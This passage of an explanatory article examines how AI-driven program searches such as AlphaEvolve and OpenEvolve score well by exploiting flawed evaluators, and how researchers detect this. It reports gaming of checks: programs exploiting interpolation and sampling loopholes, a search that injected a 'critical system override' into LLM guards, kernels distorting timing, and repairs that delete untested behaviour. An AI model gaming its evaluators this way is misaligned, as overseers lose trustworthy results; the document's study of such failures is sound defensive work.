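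One problem asks how few triangles a large network can contain if it has a given share of all possible links. The answer is a known curve. Each program had to return 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each network's share of possible triangles against its share of possible links, joined the points with straight lines, and measured the area underneath. Smaller areas scored better.

This was a mistake, because parts of the true curve bulge upwards, and a straight line between two points on such a part runs below it. A network with half of all possible links can have no triangles, while one with two-thirds must contain at least 22.2% of the possible triangles. The line between these two points gives 13.3% for a network with 60% of the links, but the true minimum is 14.2%. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and the resulting area was smaller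 than the area under the optimal curve. All 100 networks were valid, but the evaluator also gave credit for points between them that no network can reach.

Georgiev and colleagues replaced the lines with provable limits. As the share of links grows, the minimum share of triangles never falls, and it rises at most three times as fast. The new score gave a program credit only for what could be proved from its networks. With this score, the search converged on the correct curve.

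Another score depended on integrals, which the evaluator estimated by sampling a function at a limited number of points. A function that is almost zero at those points and large between them therefore appeared to have almost no area underneath. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the estimate and received an impossibly high score. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, which a computer can integrate by adding up rectangles.

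Some loopholes are ordinary programming errors. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes programs that raised their scores by returning a type of value the evaluator wasn't written to handle. An evaluator can also mishandle an unusual value of the right type. For example, an evaluator that rejects answers whose error is greater than 0.01 will accept an answer whose error is NaN ("not a number"), because every such comparison with NaN is false. Google DeepMind's interface for setting up AlphaEvolve experiments now includes an LLM that looks for known loopholes before a search begins. This should prevent familiar mistakes, but a search may still find a new loophole.

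Evaluators that contain LLMs are especially easy to exploit. Georgiev and colleagues invented a puzzle in which three doors hide $0, $100 and $110, and cheap LLMs play three guards. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about the prize behind Door A. A program can ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door, and its score is its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

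AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that wins $110 every time if the guards follow their rules. It averaged only $83, because the LLMs playing the guards often misunderstood questions about how they would answer another question. Clearer wording raised the average to $94, and telling the guard that a system error had occurred raised it to $103. The final variant declared a "critical system override" that required the guard to tell the truth, and it earned the full $110. This variant no longer solved the puzzle, since a guard who always lies would ignore the order. The search had replaced a correct solution with an incorrect one because the evaluator scored the correct one too low.

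A broader workload can even make an evaluator weaker. In another experiment, programs had to identify hidden mathematical functions, partly by questioning an LLM that had access to them. To prevent overfitting, Georgiev and colleagues tested each program on about 100 functions. That took hundreds of LLM calls per program, so they could afford only a very cheap model. The best programs phrased their questions so that the model revealed the formula in its reply. Limiting the model to "yes" or "no" stopped this, though many of its answers were still wrong.

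Stricter checks also take longer. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast check in ordinary computer arithmetic, which could let errors through, with a slower one that used exact fractions. For another, they measured polynomials at fewer points during the search than afterwards. A stricter final check is enough for a single mathematical object, but a program that passes one can still fail on inputs the check didn't cover.

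### Coverage gaps, overfitting and exploits

A high score can mislead in different ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Problem | What went wrong | Example | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient coverage | The workload leaves out a kind of input | Tilings tested only on perfect squares | Inputs of the missing kind |
| Overfitting | The search fitted the program to features of the workload | Bin-packing rules tuned to one range of item sizes | Valid inputs that had no influence on the search |
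| Evaluator exploit | The evaluator gives too high a score to an output | Straight lines below the triangle curve | The same inputs with a stricter evaluator |

The block-sum bug is a coverage problem and could occur without any search, since a person could also forget the remainder. Overfitting requires selection or tuning. The warehouse example had both problems, because the search gained speed by exploiting a gap in the workload. Adding the missing stock levels would have exposed the counting program, but testing on more networks would not have corrected the area under the triangle curve. Conversely, even an exact comparison of sums would never reveal the block-sum bug if every array had 1,024 entries.

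Some gains fail only at sizes that no workload could include. In one experiment, a program had to construct a set of *N* numbers, using arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, so that the set of all their sums and the set of all their products were both small. In the best known general construction, the larger of these two sets has about *N*^(3/2) members. Georgiev and colleagues averaged each program's scores over several primes to encourage a general method. For primes near one billion, AlphaEvolve brought the size of the larger set slightly below *N*^(3/2), which looked like an advance.

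With help from Deep Think, they analysed the algorithm and concluded that the advantage came from the sets being small and would become negligible for larger ones. A related formula contains log log *N*, which grows extremely slowly. For primes near one billion, *N* is about 32,000 and log log *N* is about 2.3. Doubling that value would take an *N* with 47 digits. No test could have reached such sizes, so they could discover the problem only by understanding the method.

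Georgiev and colleagues also found that giving AlphaEvolve less information can help it produce programs that generalise. When they wanted a construction that worked for every *n*, they showed it its earlier solutions only for small *n*. They suggest that this encourages more fundamental ideas, though they base the comparison on their experience with several problems rather than a controlled experiment.

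### Sensible models and extreme winners

LLMs learn from human code and mostly write programs that look reasonable, so an engineer might expect few variants to contain tricks or careless omissions. Amrollahi and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each write programs for 342 small tasks with formal specifications in the proof assistant Lean. Of the 684 programs, 382 passed their tests. The model that wrote each passing program then had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, up to 50 more to prove that it broke its specification.

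The models proved 66 programs correct and none incorrect, leaving 316 undecided. Amrollahi and colleagues think most of the undecided programs are plausibly correct because the tasks are simple, but they caution that an incorrect program could also remain undecided if the model failed to find a counterexample or to prove that it was one. They also report that when researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, roughly a third of the solutions that had passed the original tests failed.

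Even if most LLM-written code is sensible, the winner of a search may not be typical. In the Lean experiment, each model submitted one program per task, and nobody selected for speed. An evolutionary search generates thousands of programs and keeps the ones that score best. Suppose one variant in 1,000 contains an invalid shortcut that makes it faster than every correct variant. A search that produces 1,000 independent variants has a 63% chance of including at least one with such a shortcut. With 5,000 variants, the chance is over 99%. The search needs to find the shortcut only once, because the variant that contains it can then become a parent.

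Searches for speed also tend to favor programs that skip untested steps. Handling the last few entries of an array, checking for negative numbers, and rejecting a malformed request all take time. If no test depends on one of these steps, a variant that omits it does the same scored work with fewer operations. The score doesn't reward keeping such a step, though it may survive because removing it saves too little time to measure or because the LLM never removes it.

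### The precedent from automated program repair

Researchers who build software repair tools have previously seen programs lose behaviour that no test checks. GenProg, a well-known repair system that predates LLMs, takes a faulty program that fails at least one test in its test suite and uses genetic programming to change the code until every test passes. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects drawn from real software.

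In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the patches from GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE. They first checked whether each patch produced the right outputs for the inputs in its test suite, and then whether it was actually correct.

| System | Defects attempted | Reported as fixed | Right outputs on the test inputs | Correct patch |
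|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

The largest drop for GenProg came from errors in the evaluators. For 37 of its 55 reported fixes, no patch gave the right outputs even on the test inputs. Some test scripts ignored the program's output and checked only that it ended with exit code 0, which normally signals success. The other 18 defects had patches that did pass their tests, but for 16 of them, every such patch was wrong. For each incorrect patch, Qi and colleagues had an input that exposed the error.

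GenProg produced 110 patches that gave the right outputs on the test inputs, and 104 of them amounted to deleting a single piece of functionality. For example, if a program crashes while reading the comments in an image file, and no test checks the comments, deleting the code that reads them stops the crash and makes every test pass. Some of GenProg's patches removed important checks and introduced new security vulnerabilities.

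To test how little a repair tool had to do to get these scores, Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only remove functionality. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects and correct patches for three. With these test suites, Kali did at least as well as each of the more elaborate systems, which could also add new logic.

These numbers don't predict how often AlphaEvolve's programs are wrong. GenProg failed partly because it could make only limited changes to the code. When Qi and colleagues reran it with corrected scripts and additional tests, it produced no patches for the defects it had previously patched incorrectly. They cite a later system whose possible edits included correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, only three of which GenProg could have produced. The collection was also imperfect, since 36 of the "defects" were deliberate changes to what the software did.

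An LLM can write a much wider range of code than GenProg, and its training on human code probably helps. Prophet, another system that Qi and colleagues discuss, learned from successful human patches which features to look for, and it generated correct patches for 14 of the defects. An optimiser such as AlphaEvolve also has an easier task than a repair tool, because it starts with a working program and can always return to it. But like GenProg, it can score better by removing behaviour that no test checks.

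Human-written code has bugs too, and companies routinely release it after it passes a set of tests. Amrollahi and colleagues give the example of binary search in Java's standard library. The code finds the middle of a range by adding the two end positions and halving the sum. In a very large array, the sum exceeds the largest number a 32-bit integer can hold, and the calculation goes wrong. The tests never used an array that large, and the bug went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

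Passing tests is limited evidence of correctness for human-written code too, but a person's patch is usually more likely to be correct before it is tested. Suppose experienced programmers write 1,000 patches, of which 900 are correct, and the test suite passes all the correct patches and 20% of the incorrect ones. Then 920 patches pass, and 98% of those are correct. If an automatic generator produces 1,000 patches, of which only 20 are correct, the same test suite passes 216, and only 9% of those are correct. Qi and colleagues found that human patches for the defects GenProg was tested on were typically correct, and concluded that a test suite good enough for human developers may not be good enough for an automated system.

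Programs written by LLMs probably fall somewhere between these two examples. The difference between people and search systems is also one of degree, since a programmer who keeps editing until the tests pass is running a small adaptive search. But a programmer usually tries far fewer versions and can often explain why the last one should work on untested inputs. A score from an evolutionary search comes with no such explanation. *AIChilles* investigates how often the winning programs fail for systems programs, and other studies do so for GPU kernels.

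## Evolved systems programs tested on new workloads

Researchers at the University of Maryland and Carnegie Mellon University built AIChilles, a tool that looks for valid workloads on which an evolved program does worse than its base program. Their June 2026 paper, also titled *AIChilles*, reports that the tool found 49 weaknesses in 30 evolved programs, each the highest-scoring program from the search that produced it.

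The 30 programs cover every combination of three frameworks (OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and Engram), two LLMs (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6) and five applications.

| Application | What the program decides | What the search's evaluator scores |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | The order in which a database runs transactions that share data | Total completion time |
| EPLB | How many copies each expert gets, and where they go | Balance and running time |
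| Cloudcast | The routes for copying data between clouds | Transfer cost |
| LLM-SQL | The order of rows and columns in a table that an LLM reads | Reuse of earlier work, and running time |
| Prism | Which GPU hosts which LLM | Pressure on the GPUs' memory, and success rate |

Only two of these evaluators score the program's running time, and none scores how much memory it uses.

The tool uses P as the oracle and counts any regression from P in correctness, running time, memory or solution quality as a weakness. Because it only has to compare two programs, it works even if nobody knows the best possible schedule or placement. It cannot detect a fault that both programs share.

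The researchers began by reading evolved code for Prism. P is 45 lines long, OpenEvolve's version 66 and Engram's 456. Engram's program tries many orders and placement rules, and after each complete placement it runs up to 25 rounds of checks on whether swapping models between any two GPUs would help. Going from 8 GPUs to 64 raises the number of pairs to check from 28 to 2,016, a factor of 72.

### How the tool searches for failures

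A tester first needs to know which workloads are valid, but these programs come with no description of them. The limits are scattered across the evaluator, its helper functions and constants. The tool parses the evaluator's Python code and collects the constants, default values and literal arguments that relate to the workload. This produces the same list every time, whereas an LLM agent working alone on Prism found very different numbers of parameters between runs.

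An agent then reads the list together with the source code and infers the permitted ranges and constraints. In Prism, for example, every model has to fit on one GPU. If the tool ignored that constraint, it could generate a model too large for any GPU and wrongly attribute the resulting crash to P′. The workload generator is based on these inferred ranges and constraints, and the tool tests it by running its workloads on P. If P fails, the agent uses the error message to correct the generator, and one correction was always enough.

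This procedure defines the input domain broadly. The prompt instructs the agent to vary the size of the system, such as 8, 16, 32 and 64 GPUs, even if the original program treats that number as a constant. A workload counts as valid if it meets the inferred constraints and P can process it, even if nobody who runs such a system has confirmed that the workload could occur.

The search uses four agents, one for each type of weakness, which share the budget equally. A single agent tended to find one crash and then propose small variations of it. In a comparison on Prism and transaction scheduling, the single agent found one type of weakness in each application, while the specialised agents found three. Each agent modifies a stored workload, and the tool runs both programs on the result. The tool uses the measurements to judge whether P′ has failed, so an agent cannot report a weakness that doesn't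 exist.

The tool records how often each line of P′ runs so that it doesn't keep finding the same failure. Suppose a program compares every item in a list with every other item. Lists of 10 and 1,000 items run the same lines, but the comparison runs about 100 times for the short list and a million times for the long one. The counts distinguish these workloads, which matters because only the long list might reveal a slowdown. In the researchers' comparison, using these counts uncovered more distinct weaknesses than using either the paths taken through the code or the numerical distance between workloads.

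The tool uses evolutionary search to find workloads that test the evolved programs. It stores these workloads in a MAP-Elites grid, the same kind of archive that several of the evolutionary frameworks use for programs. Each cell covers one pattern of execution and keeps the workload with the largest gap between P and P′.

Finally, the tool groups the failing workloads. For each one, it finds the *trigger function*, which is the function in P′ whose lines dominate the run. Workloads with the same type of weakness and the same trigger function count as one weakness.

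### Where the 49 weaknesses were

Of the 49 weaknesses, 25 concern running time, 11 memory, 7 correctness and 6 solution quality. Time and memory account for almost three-quarters, which is unsurprising because most evaluators don't score them.

*AIChilles* found at least one weakness in all six evolved programs for Prism. Prism also had the highest concentration of quality regressions, which are easy to miss in production because the program still returns a valid placement. Transaction scheduling had the worst resource problems. The scheduler that AdaEvolve produced with GPT-5 had five weaknesses in running time and four in memory use.

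The tool found nothing wrong with some programs, including the EPLB program from AdaEvolve and GPT-5, but it found correctness, memory and quality weaknesses in the one from AdaEvolve and Claude Opus 4.6. Engram's programs had fewer weaknesses than those from the other two frameworks. In the transaction scheduler, for example, Engram kept P's basic method and added more sampling and restarts, while AdaEvolve replaced the method entirely. However, the paper's first case study describes a quality regression in Engram's Prism program, while its later tally lists none for any Engram program.

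The researchers also compared their tool with four other ways of testing:

- Random fuzzing draws each workload at random.
- Mutational fuzzing keeps changing the workloads with the largest gaps between P and P′, altering numbers by up to 20%.
- Property-based testing uses Hypothesis, a Python library that tries to refute a stated property, in this case that P never does better than P′.
- A single LLM agent receives all four weakness conditions in one prompt.

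Each method had five six-hour runs. All of them received the workload parameters that the new tool had inferred, so they could skip the hard first step of inferring them. The results were closest for crashes, which simple changes to a workload can often cause. For running time, the new tool found up to 12 weaknesses in transaction scheduling, while no other method found more than three in any application. No other method found any quality regressions. These failures often depend on a particular combination of parameters, so changing one parameter at a time may not reveal them. A program can therefore pass six hours of random testing and still make worse decisions than the program it replaced.

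The tool got its better results without a larger budget. On Prism, it used 2.4 hours of processor time and $8.95 of LLM calls, while each conventional method used about six hours of processor time. On three of the five applications, it found all the weaknesses it reported within 20 to 30 minutes. Such a test costs about as much as the search that produced the original load balancer in *Barbarians at the Gate*.

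### A load balancer that runs out of candidates

The EPLB program from AdaEvolve and Claude Opus 4.6 has a bug that is easy to see in the code. It lies in the step that decides how many copies each expert gets. In simplified form, *AIChilles* shows this change:

```
# Base program
for each extra copy:
    find the expert with the highest load per copy
    give that expert one more copy

# Evolved program
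for each batch of b extra copies (b is at most 20):
    candidates = the b experts with the highest load per copy,
                 or all experts if there are fewer than b
    for slot = 0 to b - 1:
        give candidates[slot] one more copy
```

The evolved program saves time by ranking the experts once per batch instead of once per copy. Suppose a model has 8 experts and the system has room for 288 copies in total. A batch of 20 copies needs 20 candidates, but the ranked list contains only 8, in slots 0 to 7, so the program crashes when the loop reaches slot 8. P handles the same workload because it never needs more than one candidate at a time.

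This crash can occur only if the model has fewer than 20 experts. The failing workload has an odd configuration, with an average of 36 copies of each expert. A company that serves only models with hundreds of experts would never encounter the bug, but it matters for a general-purpose library, whose users may run models of any size. An engineer could fix it by limiting each batch to the number of experts.

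That fix would still leave a quality problem. Suppose three experts have loads of 90, 20 and 10, with one copy each, and there is room for three more copies. P gives the first extra copy to the busiest expert, whose load per copy falls to 45. This is still the highest, so P gives the same expert the other two copies, which lowers its load per copy to 22.5. The evolved program ranks the experts once and gives each of them one extra copy. The busiest expert's copies then carry 45 each, twice as much as under P.

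The researchers measured this loss of balance on new workloads and found that it grew with the number of experts and layers. The evaluator had not detected it. On the original benchmark, AdaEvolve's program scored 0.141 and P scored 0.126.

### A scheduler whose search grows with its input

When two database transactions need the same data, one may have to wait for the other, so running transactions in a good order reduces the total waiting time. To fill each position in the order, P samples a fixed number of the remaining transactions, estimates how much each would add to the total time, and appends the one with the lowest estimate.

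The scheduler from AdaEvolve and GPT-5 searches much more extensively. It creates several starting orders, uses two methods that explore many partial schedules side by side, and then tries to improve complete schedules by moving transactions. This helps on small workloads, but the program also stores a full copy of every partial schedule it examines, along with its estimated cost.

As a rough estimate, the program needs 1 + 2 + … + *N* = *N*(*N* + 1)/2 entries to store every partial schedule on the way to one complete order of *N* transactions. That is 5,050 entries for 100 transactions, about 500,000 for 1,000 and about 50 million for 10,000. The actual search explores many orders, whereas P keeps only one partial schedule.

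Memory grew faster in other evolved programs too. For the programs from AdaEvolve and Claude Opus 4.6, *AIChilles* reports that the scheduler's memory grows with *N*² instead of *N*, and that Prism's grows with the number of models times the number of GPUs instead of their sum. With 100 models and 50 GPUs, that is 5,000 instead of 150. A table of 5,000 numbers is still small, so the difference is a practical problem only on much larger clusters.

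The GPT-5 scheduler has a similar flaw in its running time. Its final stage stops after a set number of attempts in a row fail to find an improvement, and every success resets the count. If the limit is 100 and one attempt in every 90 succeeds, the stage keeps running for as long as that continues, and longer lists usually have more improvements to find.

A database can't start work until it has the schedule. If its transactions normally finish in milliseconds, a scheduler that runs for several seconds adds more delay than it saves. The delay is likely to be worst under heavy load, when many transactions compete for the same data and the search has many similar orders to explore.

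### Putting the test inside the search

The researchers then tried to prevent such weaknesses, using AdaEvolve with Claude Opus 4.6. In one experiment, they added warnings about all four types of weakness to the prompt. In another, they ran their tool on every new variant for 100 rounds. If it found a failing workload, the variant received a penalty of −100, and the LLM received the workload and the type of weakness as feedback. The penalty presumably replaced the variant's score, because subtracting 100 points from a scheduler with 4,081 would still have left it far above every safer one.

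| Application | Base program | AdaEvolve | With warnings | With the tool in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 2,725 | 4,081 | 3,185 | 2,832 |
| Prism | 21.89 | 26.25 | 24.22 | 21.89 |
| LLM-SQL | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| EPLB | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.153 |
| Cloudcast (lower is better) | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 | 627.1 |

Despite the warnings, each of the five programs still had at least one weakness, and together they showed all four types. The scheduler lost much of its benchmark gain and still used too much time and memory. The test covered only one set of warnings, one framework and one model, so more specific instructions might work better, such as a prompt that states the largest workload the program has to handle and how long it may take.

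With the tool in the loop, the final programs had no weaknesses that the tool could find, but much of their improvement over P was gone. *AIChilles* reports that the gain fell from 49% to 3.9% for the scheduler, from 19% to zero for Prism, and from 5.5% to 2.9% for LLM-SQL. There was no gain to reduce on Cloudcast, because AdaEvolve had not originally beaten P there.

The load balancer's score rose from 0.141 to 0.153, so removing weaknesses doesn't always reduce a program's score. The failing workloads may have led the LLM to a better design. The increase may also have been luck, since results vary from run to run and the paper gives only one score for each setup.

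The long search did find better orders on the benchmark, so the scheduler's smaller gain doesn't make the original 49% false. The search may also find better orders on other workloads of similar size. But this experiment found almost no way to achieve that improvement without a large increase in time or memory on some valid workload. An engineer could still use the evolved scheduler for short lists, with a guard that sends longer ones to P. The guard's limit would have to be based on measurements, because the running time also depends on how many transactions compete for the same data.

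### How much the count of 49 shows

The count of 49 depends on how much extra time, extra memory or lost quality counts as a weakness. The user sets the limits for time (*F*ₜ) and memory (*F*ₘ), and *AIChilles* never gives the values it used, although 36 of the 49 weaknesses depend on them. For example, if P takes 1 millisecond and P′ takes 3, P′ has a weakness at a factor of 2 but not at a factor of 5. The threshold for quality is also slightly unclear, because the formal definition counts any loss, while the prompt for the single-agent comparison asks for losses of more than 5%.

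The conditions treat time and quality separately, but a user may be willing to trade one for the other. Suppose a scheduler takes 10 seconds longer to run than P but shortens an overnight job by 20 minutes. If P takes less than a second, the scheduler has a time weakness, yet it is the better program for this job. The same 10 seconds would be unacceptable for a customer waiting at a checkout. Only someone who knows how the program will be used can decide which of the 25 time weaknesses matter.

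Counting weaknesses by trigger function also distorts the total. Two mistakes that slow down the same function count as one weakness. One mistake can count as two if it slows down different functions on different workloads. A program with many small functions also has more possible triggers than one with a few long ones. The total is therefore a poor basis for ranking frameworks. The individual cases are stronger evidence, because anyone can run both programs on the same workload and compare the results.

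The mitigation test used the same tool to filter the variants and judge the winners, so a winning program might still fail a longer search or another kind of test. The tool also gave the LLM the workloads on which variants failed, so those workloads influenced later variants and no longer counted as held-out. Testing the final programs with a method that played no part in producing them would be more convincing.

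The study also didn't compare the evolved programs with people's attempts to improve P. P is a simple program in each case, and a skilled engineer might also write a version that scored higher on the benchmark but used more memory on large inputs. The study shows that evolved programs can be worse than their base programs on valid workloads, but not that they are worse than programs people have optimised for the same score.

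The researchers reported their findings to the AdaEvolve and Engram teams, who acknowledged that a stronger search may exploit the benchmark score more aggressively if the evaluator rewards nothing else. This agrees with the argument about fixed workloads, though the researchers didn't test whether better search leads to more weaknesses.

### Contest programs on private tests

A tool that looks for failures can show that they exist, but not how often users would encounter them. Held-out tests that weren't chosen to be hard for evolved programs give a better idea of how often failures occur. Pelleriti and colleagues had such tests for the programming contests in EvoTrace, their collection of complete search records. AtCoder, the Japanese company that runs these contests, judges entries on private tests, which the searches had not used.

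Pelleriti and colleagues took 30 search-problem pairs, covering ten problems, and re-scored the programs that had set new records on the public tests. They measured the change in AtCoder rating points from the base program to the final one.

| Framework | Combinations scored | Better on public and private tests | Better on public tests but worse on private ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 |
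| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 |

In nine of the 30 cases, the improvement carried over to the private tests. In another nine, the program did worse on those tests than its base program, and in the remaining 12 the private result didn't change. Pelleriti and colleagues write that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but by their own counts, three were above that level.

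Six of the nine losses were 200 rating points or less, and EvoX's three, of 1, 3 and 45 points, could be noise. But on one problem, ShinkaEvolve's final program lost 1,610 points on the private tests after improving on the public ones, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the same problem. OpenEvolve lost 1,995 points on another. Pelleriti and colleagues found that overfitting depended more on the problem than on the framework, so a framework's good record on one task is weak evidence that it will do well on the next.

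### A classifier evolved for Gemini

The same gap appeared when Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve a *probe* for its own LLM, Gemini. A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers an LLM computes internally while it processes a prompt. The probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) had to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The base program trained an attention probe, a standard type that learns how much weight to give each part of the prompt. AlphaEvolve then generated and evaluated about 2,500 designs, scoring each by a weighted error rate on validation data.

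On the final test data, the weighted error was 3.53% for the attention probe and 2.53% for the evolved one. The improvement is probably real, since the evolved probe did better in more than 96% of the comparisons when Kramár and colleagues repeatedly resampled their results. But it was smaller than they had expected from the progress during the search.

Kramár and colleagues suspect that noise explains part of the difference. A probe's training starts from random values, and some happen to produce better scores than others. A search that keeps the best of 2,500 results therefore also selects lucky starts, just as a search for speed selects lucky timings. They think this caused a large early drop in the error. They reduced the problem by training each design from several random starts, which makes every evaluation take longer.

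The average also hides a trade-off between kinds of input. The evolved probe missed 4.76% of attack requests inside very long prompts, compared with 87.88% for the attention probe. But it missed 11.28% of known jailbreaks, which are prompts altered to get around an LLM's safeguards, compared with 2.40% for the attention probe. The score that guided AlphaEvolve included attacks in long prompts but not jailbreaks.

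The advantage disappeared in two other comparisons. Kramár and colleagues tested both designs on public classification tasks with another LLM, Gemma 2, and scored how well they separated the two classes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The median score was 0.9834 for the attention probe and 0.9833 for the evolved one. They also recalculated the cyberattack results with missed attacks counting one-fifth as much, which gave an error of 0.94% for the attention probe and 0.96% for the evolved one.

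Kramár and colleagues recommend tracking measures that the search doesn't optimise. They usually ran a short search first, looked into why the held-out results lagged behind the score, and fixed the evaluator before starting a longer search.

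## Evolved and generated GPU kernels under stricter tests

Thousands of AI-written GPU kernels are public, and many have passed the same simple check, so researchers can test that check at scale. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one heavy calculation on a graphics processor, such as multiplying two matrices. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, has 250 problems. In each, the task is to write a kernel that does the same calculation as a given piece of PyTorch code, but faster.

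KernelBench's original check runs both programs on five random inputs. All five have the same *shape*, meaning the same number of rows, columns and so on, as Sarkar (2026) describes in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*. The usual tolerance is 0.01, both absolute and relative, according to Shah and Shrestha (2026) in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*. The inputs are usually random numbers between 0 and 1, which leaves negative numbers untested.

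### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, introduced the AI CUDA Engineer. This system uses evolutionary search to turn PyTorch operations into kernels written in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs. The company announced large speed-ups over PyTorch but had to correct its claims because some kernels had exploited flaws in the evaluator. Shah and Shrestha list the system among those whose kernels exploited the way the evaluator measured time. More test inputs alone wouldn't have solved this, since a kernel can return the right output and still distort the measured time.

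The team later published robust-kbench, a harder benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions and uses LLMs to screen them for errors. Shah and Shrestha agree with its diagnosis but object to the LLM screening, because an LLM can wrongly approve a kernel and someone then has to measure how often that happens.

### Bugs hidden by one size or a loose tolerance

Sarkar tested the standard kind of check on 24 kernels, of which 15 were correct and nine contained mistakes that Sarkar had inserted by hand. LLMs are known to make these mistakes, but none of the kernels came from an evolutionary search or directly from an LLM.

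The stricter test compared each kernel with a 64-bit reference on 30 random cases per number format. It included awkward sizes, such as 3, 7 and 1,025, and used a separate tolerance for each operation and format. It rejected all nine faulty kernels, which a fixed-size check had accepted, and passed all 15 correct ones. Sarkar then added another correct kernel and another faulty one, and got the same pass/fail results on five GPU models.

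One of the bugs, in a softmax kernel that reads each row in blocks, appears only at some row lengths. If a row has three entries and the block has room for four, the kernel should fill the empty place with −∞, which adds exp(−∞) = 0 to the sum. The faulty kernel fills it with 0, which adds exp(0) = 1, so for a row of three zeros it returns 1/4 for each entry instead of 1/3. A row that fills its block exactly has no empty place and doesn't trigger the bug. The kernel failed 13 of 30 mixed cases but none of ten cases with regular sizes.

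Only three of the nine bugs depend on size in this way. The other six change the result at almost every size, and Sarkar recommends tighter tolerances for those. One is a GELU kernel that omits a factor of 0.5 and so returns exactly twice the right answer. It could pass under the KernelBench tolerance above only if no correct output were larger than about 0.0101. KernelBench would catch this bug because GELU's outputs go up to 0.84 for inputs between 0 and 1. The fixed-size check that accepted it must have had a looser tolerance or much smaller inputs.

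KernelBench would also miss another bug at any size. Leaky ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01, but the faulty kernel multiplies them by 0.1. If every test input is positive, the kernel's output is correct. The stricter test caught all nine bugs, so it can find these kinds of mistakes. The result doesn't show how common they are, because Sarkar chose the bugs.

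### What 1,487 kernels were rejected for

Shah and Shrestha used LLM-written kernels from Dr. Kernel, a project that trains LLMs to write kernels in Triton, a GPU language based on Python. The project released 8,920 training examples, each ending in a kernel. These kernels were not selected through an evolutionary search.

Shah and Shrestha selected seven types of operation and removed kernels that had no recorded speed-up, lacked a suitable input or had a compilation problem, which left 2,638 kernels. The dataset has no column for correctness, so they assumed that a kernel with a recorded speed-up had passed the project's own tests. This assumption is reasonable but not certain.

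Their verifier has twelve tests based on Veit's *Kernel Contracts*, ten of which apply to these kernels. A kernel can fail more than one.

| Requirement | Kernels that failed | Share of kernels tested |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid and infinite values carry through as in PyTorch | 868 | 34.2% |
| Right values on varied inputs, including very large and very small ones | 608 | 23.6% |
| Right values at other sizes | 420 | 18.1% |
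| A 32-bit running total for 16-bit inputs | 352 | 13.8% |
| Rounding error in sums stays within a calculated bound | 351 | 13.7% |
| Right values in three number formats | 287 | 11.3% |
| Numbers extremely close to zero treated as in PyTorch | 238 | 9.3% |
| Right sum when the order of addition matters most | 136 | 5.3% |
| Identical output on five runs | 126 | 4.9% |
| Output on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |

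KernelBench's check accepted 2,472 of the 2,638 kernels, but the verifier rejected 1,487 of those (60.2% of the accepted kernels, or 56.4% of the whole set). Only 14 kernels passed the verifier and failed KernelBench's check. With its tolerance tightened to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers, KernelBench's check still accepted 1,263 kernels that the verifier rejected, so the loose tolerance explains only a small part of the disagreement.

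The most common failure involves NaN, the value that marks an invalid result. ReLU returns the larger of *x* and 0. PyTorch's version returns NaN if *x* is NaN, but a GPU's basic maximum function ignores the NaN and returns 0. A kernel that uses this function fails the test, even though it gives the right answer for every ordinary number.

The test for invalid and infinite values has a large effect on the headline figures. Shah and Shrestha report that 39.5% of the kernels fail however loose the tolerance, but that share falls to 8.7% without the test. The share with any failure falls less, from 62.1% to 42.9%.

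Some of the other failures are plainly bugs. One matrix multiplication kernel writes every result to the same memory, so a second call overwrites the first result. This memory reuse is also the reason for its recorded speed-up of 4.04 times. Another kernel, which rescales a list of numbers, returns NaN when the inputs are around one million.

Shah and Shrestha ran KernelBench's own code on 1,030 of the kernels, and its results matched those of their copy of the check 98.5% of the time. They also traced 31 disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 broken, eight dependent on the tolerance and seven outside the scope of the test. Seven kernels they had written themselves passed every test that applied, but they had used six of the seven to set the tolerances. Established library kernels written by other people would have been a better test for false alarms.

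One of their arguments doesn't work. A checker that was merely stricter than KernelBench would reject everything KernelBench rejects and more, so the two would disagree in only one direction. They claim it would disagree in both, and cite their own verifier's 1,487-to-14 split as evidence that it isn't merely stricter. But that split is compatible with the verifier being too strict. The individual bugs and the hand-traced cases are better evidence that it isn't simply too strict.

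The same paper tests 213 kernels from the archive of the AI CUDA Engineer, which did come from evolutionary search. The archive marked all of them as correct, but every one failed at least one test, mostly because they were written only for 32-bit numbers and the verifier also used 16-bit ones. Shah and Shrestha set those failures aside, which left 43 kernels (20.2%) with some other failure. Of these, 37 failed at a new input size, and only one returned wrong values on varied inputs at the original size.

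These evolved kernels therefore did better than the training examples from Dr. Kernel, but the comparison isn't fair because the archive kernels all came from the simplest set of problems and were written in a different language. No study in this section compares evolved and ordinary LLM-written kernels on the same problems with the same tests.

### Fixed sizes and shortcuts

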